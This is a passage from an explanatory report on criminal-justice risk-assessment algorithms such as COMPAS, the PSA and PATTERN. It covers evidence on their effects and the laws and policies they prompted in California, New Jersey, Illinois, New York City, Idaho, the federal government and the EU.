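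The evidence suggests that risk scores affect judges' decisions less than either side expected. Stevenson (2019), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied more than a million criminal cases in Kentucky, which made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. If judges had followed the recommendations, they would have released about 90% of defendants immediately without money bail, but they did so for only about 29%. The overall release rate rose slightly, then gradually fell back as judges returned to their old habits, while missed court dates and pretrial crime increased. After allowing for regional trends, Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention.

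Kentucky's law changed several things at once, so a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives clearer evidence about the score's effect. Court staff gave the judge the PSA report in a randomly chosen share of cases and withheld it in the rest. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) analysed 1,891 cases in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* and found that the report had little overall effect on the judge's decisions, defendants' later behaviour or racial differences. There were hints that it led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men with high scores. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed the trial again in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* They found that the PSA did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy in imposing cash bail, and that following it mechanically would have been less accurate than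 the judge's own decisions.

Cowgill (2018), a study cited by Robinson and Koepke, supports the critics' fear about race. It compared defendants just above and just below the COMPAS cut-off between low and medium risk. Crossing the cut-off on the violence scale added about two months in jail for Black defendants but had no statistically detectable effect on jail time for white defendants. The same label can therefore lead to different treatment by race, as Stevenson and Doleac also found at sentencing in Virginia.

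There is little evidence here for either the hope that risk scores would empty jails or the fear that they would fill them. Robinson and Koepke quote a 2019 review that found only weak evidence that the tools reduce incarceration. Research so far has not shown that the tools are worse than the judges' bias they would replace. There is a stronger case for spending reform money on release rules and reminders, because these act directly on the problem.

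### California: SB 10 and Proposition 25

California state senator Robert Hertzberg introduced SB 10, a bill to end money bail, in December 2016 with civil rights groups as cosponsors. Early versions allowed risk scores only to inform the conditions of a person's release and required the tools to be "equally accurate" across racial groups. In the summer of 2018, the ACLU of California, one of the cosponsors, still said the bill was consistent with the national statement of principles.

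Legislators then rewrote the bill. In the final version, most people arrested for misdemeanours would go home within 12 hours, and staff would assess the risk of nearly everyone else. Those with low scores would generally be released, local court rules would decide what happened to many people with medium scores, and those with high scores would stay in jail until their first court hearing. Prosecutors could then ask for detention until trial.

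Silicon Valley De-Bug, an original cosponsor that works with defendants' families, withdrew its support for SB 10 and called the bill a "bait and switch". It objected that scores would now help decide who was detained, and that agencies employing peace officers would run the assessments. It also thought Humphrey, the man accused of stealing the cologne, would probably have faced a presumption of detention under the new law. The ACLU of California moved to neutral and then to opposition, saying the bill was not guaranteed to reduce detention substantially. Common Dreams (2018) reported that the Essie Justice Group, a group of women with imprisoned relatives, dropped its support two weeks before the bill passed, after endorsing it for two years. Governor Jerry Brown signed the bill that August.

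The state's Judicial Council, which makes rules for the courts, then drafted instructions for using the scores, with warnings much like four of the five *Loomis* cautions. Upturn (2018), writing on behalf of seven organisations, replied that warnings were not enough and that the council should ban secret or unvalidated tools outright. It also complained that the draft told judges to give a score "significant weight" without saying what that meant.

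The draft also required judges to consider whether researchers had questioned a tool's fairness to racial groups. Upturn cited the proofs by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues to argue that researchers will always be able to find some unfairness. This criticism was sound, but it also applies to the "equally accurate" safeguard that the coalition wanted back, because no one could be sure that a tool complied unless the law specified which kind of accuracy.

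Upturn's best argument was that a high risk score cannot show whether California law allowed a judge to detain someone. Detention was legal only if no conditions of release would be enough to protect the public and get the person to court, and the tools estimate risk before anyone has tried reminders, supervision or other help.

None of these rules took effect. PBS SoCal reported that a trade association for bail businesses organised a referendum petition that suspended the law in January 2019 and put it on the November 2020 ballot as Proposition 25. The industry had a financial reason to oppose the law, since it had collected about $560 million in California bail fees in 2018, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office.

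The industry's campaign used the civil rights groups' argument. In the official voter guide, the California Secretary of State's *Prop 25*, the No side attacked "computer-based profiling" and quoted the president of the state NAACP, who signed its argument. Clayton had cited ProPublica's COMPAS report for the same cause that August, crediting it with triggering "a huge wave of interest in algorithms". He also claimed that the algorithms rate everyone from a high-crime area as riskier, but the PSA does not consider where people live.

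Unlike the bail companies, Human Rights Watch and the ACLU of Southern California wanted money bail to end. They opposed Proposition 25 because they thought the replacement would carry over the racial bias of the existing system, HuffPost reported. The ACLU's Northern California affiliate stayed neutral, and its director had earlier refused to join bail businesses in trying to overturn SB 10, according to IVN.

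Voters rejected the measure, with 56% against, according to EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020). It lost even though supporters outspent opponents by $15 million to $8 million. In a CalMatters article carried by Local News Matters, supporters' explanations for the loss included the split among reformers, the controversy over algorithms, confusing wording and the measure's place at the bottom of the ballot. No one knows how many people voted no because of the algorithms and how many did so to keep cash bail.

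The civil rights opponents got little of what they wanted from the outcome. California kept money bail, and most of its courts and counties were already using risk tools. The Legislative Analyst's Office had expected the law to reduce the jail population on balance, though it warned that some people who could have paid bail would stay in jail. De-Bug had feared a net increase. Neither prediction was tested, because the referendum kept the law from taking effect.

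### New Jersey and Illinois

New Jersey's reform took effect in January 2017. It nearly eliminated money bail, introduced the PSA across the state and allowed judges to detain people only after a hearing. According to the state courts' report for 2018, the pretrial jail population fell from 8,899 at the end of 2015 to 4,995 at the end of 2018. It had already fallen by more than 1,700 before the law took effect, as courts and police prepared for it. Among defendants released before trial, the share facing new charges rose slightly, from 24.2% in 2014 to 26.9% in 2017, and the court appearance rate fell from 92.7% to 89.4%.

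The results by race were more mixed. About 3,000 fewer Black people were in jail on a given day in 2018 than in 2012, but Black people made up 54% of the jail population in both years. Whether reformers could call this a success depended on whether they wanted fewer Black people in jail or smaller racial disparities.

It is hard to tell how much the PSA contributed, because police also issued far more summonses in place of arrests, which keeps people out of jail before any judge sees a score. A New Jersey court rule originally let judges treat a PSA-based recommendation against release as enough, on its face, to overcome the presumption that a defendant goes free. In *State v. Mercedes* (2018), the state's Supreme Court called for revisions because the rule suggested that a judge could detain someone on the recommendation alone.

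Illinois went further in restricting money bail and relied less on risk scores. Its Pretrial Fairness Act abolished money bail on September 18, 2023, after the state's Supreme Court upheld the law. Prosecutors who want to detain someone must file a petition and prove the case for detention at a hearing, and only certain charges qualify. Courts may use a regularly validated risk tool to help set conditions of release, but may not deny release on that basis alone. Defence lawyers are entitled to the scoring system and can challenge the tool's validity. Several of the coalition's 2018 principles are recognisable in the law, but it does not meet the coalition's first demand, to avoid the tools altogether.

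### The federal turn against cashless bail

On August 25, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against "cashless bail." It gave the Attorney General 30 days to list states and localities that had substantially eliminated money bail for crimes posing a clear threat to public safety, and directed federal agencies to identify grants and contracts they could suspend or terminate in those places. A separate order that day targeted Washington, DC. The defenders had reported in 2017 that 90% of arrestees there were released without a financial bond.

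The order concerns money bail, so a state could not satisfy it by abandoning risk scores. It puts pressure on places like Illinois that removed money bail, whether or not their judges use a risk tool. Yet the federal courts themselves rely little on money bail, and Clayton noted in 2020 that nearly every federal district was using risk assessment.

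## Which laws and bills on algorithmic accountability drew on the reporting?

The sponsors of two laws, New York City's Local Law 49 and Idaho's 2019 law on pretrial risk tools, cited ProPublica's report on COMPAS as a reason for acting. Legislators removed the most demanding provision from each bill before passing it. The sponsors of the federal Algorithmic Accountability Act raised a similar concern when they announced their bills but didn't name ProPublica. There is no established link between the report and the First Step Act, which ordered a new risk tool for federal prisons, or the European Union's AI Act.

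### New York City's Local Law 49

James Vacca, who chaired the City Council's technology committee, introduced his bill in August 2017. It would have required city agencies to publish the source code of algorithms they use to target services, impose penalties or police people, and to let members of the public run their own data through the software.

Vacca said ProPublica's investigation of criminal risk scores had inspired him, according to ProPublica's *New York City Moves to Create Accountability for Algorithms*. ProPublica was reporting on its own influence and paraphrased him, but the link still comes directly from the bill's sponsor. Vacca also had a more local motive. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), a review by advocates and researchers who had followed the process, reports that he had been unable to answer constituents' questions about decisions the city made with algorithms.

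At a crowded hearing that October, city officials objected that publishing the code would threaten privacy and cybersecurity, and that people might "game" the systems once they understood them. Most public speakers supported the bill. A later draft replaced the source code requirement with a public list of every automated system the city used, including each system's purpose and either a plan for releasing its technical details or an explanation for withholding them. By December 7 the bill had dropped these requirements too and only created a task force. The council passed it 47–0 four days later, and Mayor Bill de Blasio let it become law in January 2018 without signing it.

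Under New York City Council's *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2018), the task force was to recommend how the city should explain automated decisions to the people affected, test systems for unequal effects and deal with any harm. The law did not require the city to follow the advice or disclose proprietary information. It covered only agencies whose heads the mayor appoints. That includes the police but not the courts, so the law did not apply to a judge's use of a risk score at a bail hearing.

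The task force spent much of its first year trying to define "automated decision system". In April 2019 its chairs told the council that members still had not agreed on a definition or examined any system the city used, although members from outside government had repeatedly asked to. The city did not plan to give them a list of its systems. The AI Now Institute, a research group, then published a chart of known systems, compiled from press reports and public documents.

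De Blasio released the task force's report in November 2019, along with an executive order creating an Algorithms Management and Policy Officer. A week later, Peter Koo, Vacca's successor as committee chair, introduced a bill requiring annual reports on the systems agencies use. BetaNYC's *Council Member Peter Koo Introduces Bill to Require Reporting* (2019) describes the bill as building on Local Law 49. The bill became Local Law 35 of 2022, more than four years after the council had dropped a reporting requirement from Vacca's bill.

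### Idaho's 2019 law

Greg Chaney, a Republican in the Idaho House, introduced a bill in February 2019 that was much closer to ProPublica's subject. In his opinion piece *Predictive Algorithms in the Justice System Must Have Aggressive Oversight*, Chaney described ProPublica's test of COMPAS, university studies of accuracy, and the objections of civil rights groups, then wrote that he had introduced the bill "in light of these findings".

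The original version of the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019) would have banned pretrial risk tools until they were shown to be "free of bias". A tool had to "predict successfully at the same rate" for people in protected classes as for everyone else, with error rates balanced between them. If the first condition meant predictive parity and the second meant equal false positive and false negative rates, the bill combined Northpointe's standard with ProPublica's. Chouldechova's formula shows that no imperfect tool can meet both standards when groups have different rearrest rates. The test applied to every protected class, so a tool would have had to pass it for men and women as well as for each racial group.

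Legislators don't seem to have debated the theorem, but they soon ran into the practical problem. Chaney (2019) recalled in *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency* that users of the tools "basically admitted that they were likely to be biased", so the bill would have eliminated them. He wrote that he did not want to lose the tools, because better research might produce fairer ones. He was less worried when he told a reporter for MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools* that if a ban on bias meant losing the tools, "then maybe that's what needs to happen". Chaney himself moved the amendment that deleted the test.

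The final law has three main requirements, set out in Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118, As Amended, As Amended in the Senate* (2019):

- The public may inspect, audit and test all the documents and data that the builder used to create or validate a pretrial tool, as well as later records and written policies on its use.
- If a court has considered a score, or an expert witness has relied on one, the defendant may review all the calculations and data behind it.
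- Builders and users cannot invoke trade secrecy to avoid handing over the material on how a tool was built and validated in a criminal or civil case.

The House approved the final version 60–0, the governor signed it on March 28, and it took effect that July. It was the first state law of its kind, according to EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019).

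These rules would give a defendant much more than the written cautions Wisconsin requires, because a defence lawyer could recalculate the score. But they apply only to bail and release conditions, so they would have covered COMPAS as Broward County's judges used it but not the sentencing score Eric Loomis challenged.

ProPublica also influenced the surviving provisions less directly than Chaney's opinion piece suggests. He wrote that he drafted the bill from the 2018 coalition's principles and the work of the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, who had argued against trade secrecy in criminal cases. The deleted bias test was the part of the bill closest to ProPublica's finding.

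Idaho's courts kept using risk scores. KTVB's *Predicting risk* reports that Ada County, which includes Boise, assessed about 5,700 people between February and November 2019 with an eight-question tool adapted from Virginia's.

### PATTERN and the First Step Act

While Idaho was considering a ban on biased tools, the US Justice Department was building its own risk tool. In December 2018, five months after the civil rights coalition's statement against pretrial scores, Congress had passed the First Step Act, which required a risk and needs assessment system for federal prisons. The resulting tool, PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), adds up points for factors such as age, criminal history, misconduct in prison and completed programmes. It has separate versions for men and women, and for general and violent reoffending.

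The score affects how soon people can leave prison. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days they spend in approved programmes. Those rated minimum or low risk earn five more days if their risk has not risen over two assessments in a row. Over 360 days of programmes, a person getting the higher rate would earn 180 days of credit and a person rated medium risk would earn 120.

The act also requires the Justice Department to review the tool, PATTERN, every year, including for racial and ethnic neutrality. The fourth review, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), covers 40,293 people released between October 2018 and September 2019. Within three years, 46.8% of the men and 31.4% of the women had been rearrested or returned to federal custody. PATTERN ranked a person who reoffended above one who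 did not about 75% to 78% of the time, depending on the version and the length of follow-up. The figure for COMPAS in Broward County was about 70%.

But the review also found that the general versions overpredict the risk of Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women relative to white people, meaning that they are less likely to reoffend than white prisoners with the same score. This differs from the unequal false positive rates that ProPublica reported. PATTERN's general scores don't meet even predictive parity, the standard Northpointe used to defend COMPAS.

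The department had already changed the cut-offs between risk levels, which reduced the racial impact without removing the difference in prediction. It was also looking into training the tool on reconvictions, since some of the difference may come from using rearrests. When the review came out in August 2024, nobody knew when the reconviction data would be ready.

### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

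Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke, all Democrats, introduced the first Algorithmic Accountability Act in April 2019. The Office of Senator Ron Wyden announced the bill in *Wyden, Booker, Clarke Introduce Bill Requiring Companies To Target Bias* (2019), which quotes Wyden as saying that computers now help decide whether someone can buy a home, get a job "or even go to jail". The announcement's examples were Facebook's housing advertisements and an Amazon recruiting tool, and it did not mention COMPAS or ProPublica.

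By 2023, the bill's sponsors put less emphasis on criminal justice. When they reintroduced the bill in 2022, Clarke still spoke of algorithms that determine "who goes to prison" (Office of Representative Yvette Clarke, 2022). In *Wyden, Booker and Clarke Introduce Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2023), Booker listed biased hospital software, hiring tools and facial recognition, but not risk scores.

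All three bills would have required companies to conduct algorithmic impact assessments, which are documented studies of an automated system's accuracy, bias and effects. The 2019 bill would have required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, to write the detailed rules. It would have covered companies under the FTC's authority that made more than $50 million a year or held data on more than a million people or devices, as well as data brokers of any size.

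The 2019 text required each assessment to describe the system's design, training data and purpose, and to weigh its benefits against its costs. The assessment also had to examine the risks of privacy harms and of inaccurate or discriminatory decisions, and set out measures to reduce them. The text required companies to correct the problems they found but allowed them to keep the assessment secret.

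The 2022 and 2023 versions would also have required companies to compare a system's performance across demographic groups, consult affected people where possible, and send the FTC an annual summary. The FTC would have published a repository with limited information about the systems and hired 75 more staff. Congress enacted none of the three bills, and Wyden and Clarke introduced another in 2025.

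The 2019 bill would probably have covered Northpointe, which makes COMPAS. Even if Northpointe's own revenue was too small, the bill also covered firms that a larger company substantially owns, and the Canadian software conglomerate Constellation had bought Northpointe in 2011. The bill treated a system as high-risk if it handled information about many people's arrests or convictions, as COMPAS does.

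The later versions of the bill would probably not have covered COMPAS. They applied to "critical decisions" in education, employment, utilities, family planning, financial services, health care, housing and legal services. Bail, sentencing and parole were not on the list, although the FTC could have added decisions with similarly serious effects. Clarke talked about prison when she announced the 2022 bill, but it was less likely to cover COMPAS than the 2019 one.

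No version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act would have applied to Wisconsin's corrections department, because the FTC, which would have enforced it, regulates companies and has no authority over how a state runs its prisons and courts. At most, the 2019 bill would have made Northpointe study COMPAS for bias, without requiring it to show the results to the department, the judge or the defendant.

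### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates public authorities as well as companies. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts.

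Other tools that law enforcement authorities, including the bodies that carry out sentences, use to assess the risk of offending or reoffending count as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must check their data for bias, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. Public authorities must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use one. A tool like COMPAS, which draws on criminal records and informs a judge's decision, would probably be high-risk rather than banned. The boundary is unclear, though, because a risk score is itself a kind of profiling. A simple points checklist might not count as AI.

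The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first date applies to reoffending tools, and the second to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as machinery.

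### New guidance for American prisons

Some of the newest guidance in the United States is voluntary. In September 2026, the Council on Criminal Justice, a think tank, published *Critical Case Studies* to show agencies how to apply the council's framework for deciding whether to adopt AI tools. One case study is about writing police reports, another is about public defenders' use of general-purpose AI, and the third is about a kind of risk tool, AI software that classifies people in state prisons. None is about bail or sentencing. The case studies use hypothetical situations and do not endorse or reject particular products.

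Michigan planned to begin testing a classification system of this type in some of its men's prisons on December 1, 2026. A prisoner's security level affects freedom of movement, supervision and access to education and job training. State officials expect the new system to predict violence about 30% more accurately, but Cartwright (2026) points out in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that their announcement does not explain how they calculated the figure.

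### Do audits and disclosure help?

Audits seem to work better for fixing mistakes with an obvious correction than for reducing disparities that officials are free to tolerate. In its first review of PATTERN, the risk tool used in federal prisons, the Justice Department found errors in how the tool was scored and built, and rebuilt it as a result. But the department has reported the same kind of racial difference in review after review, and federal prisons have kept using the scores. This gives some support to the common objection that audits turn into paperwork.

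Idaho's abandoned test would have taken away that freedom, but it set a standard that perhaps no tool could meet. A more workable law would specify one measure of fairness and limit how much groups can differ on it. To write it, legislators would have to choose between the measures that ProPublica and Northpointe defended. Neither Idaho's law nor the First Step Act makes that choice.

The objection to disclosure is that vendors will not build tools if competitors can copy them. John Arnold, whose foundation funded the PSA, accepted that Idaho's bill might drive private companies out of risk assessment, "for better or for worse". According to Chaney, Arnold still supported the bill and thought philanthropy should pay for open tools instead. In *Testimony for Intro 1696-2017 (Open Algorithms Bill)*, Hidalgo (2017) told New York's council that trade secrets should never stand in the way of accountable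 government.

Arnold's reply is more practical, because the PSA had already spread to many states with its weights published. Courts can evidently get a risk tool without accepting a secret formula, at least when a wealthy foundation pays for it. The privacy objection raised in New York is harder to answer in Idaho, where the law opens the data behind a tool to the public and makes no exception for personal records.
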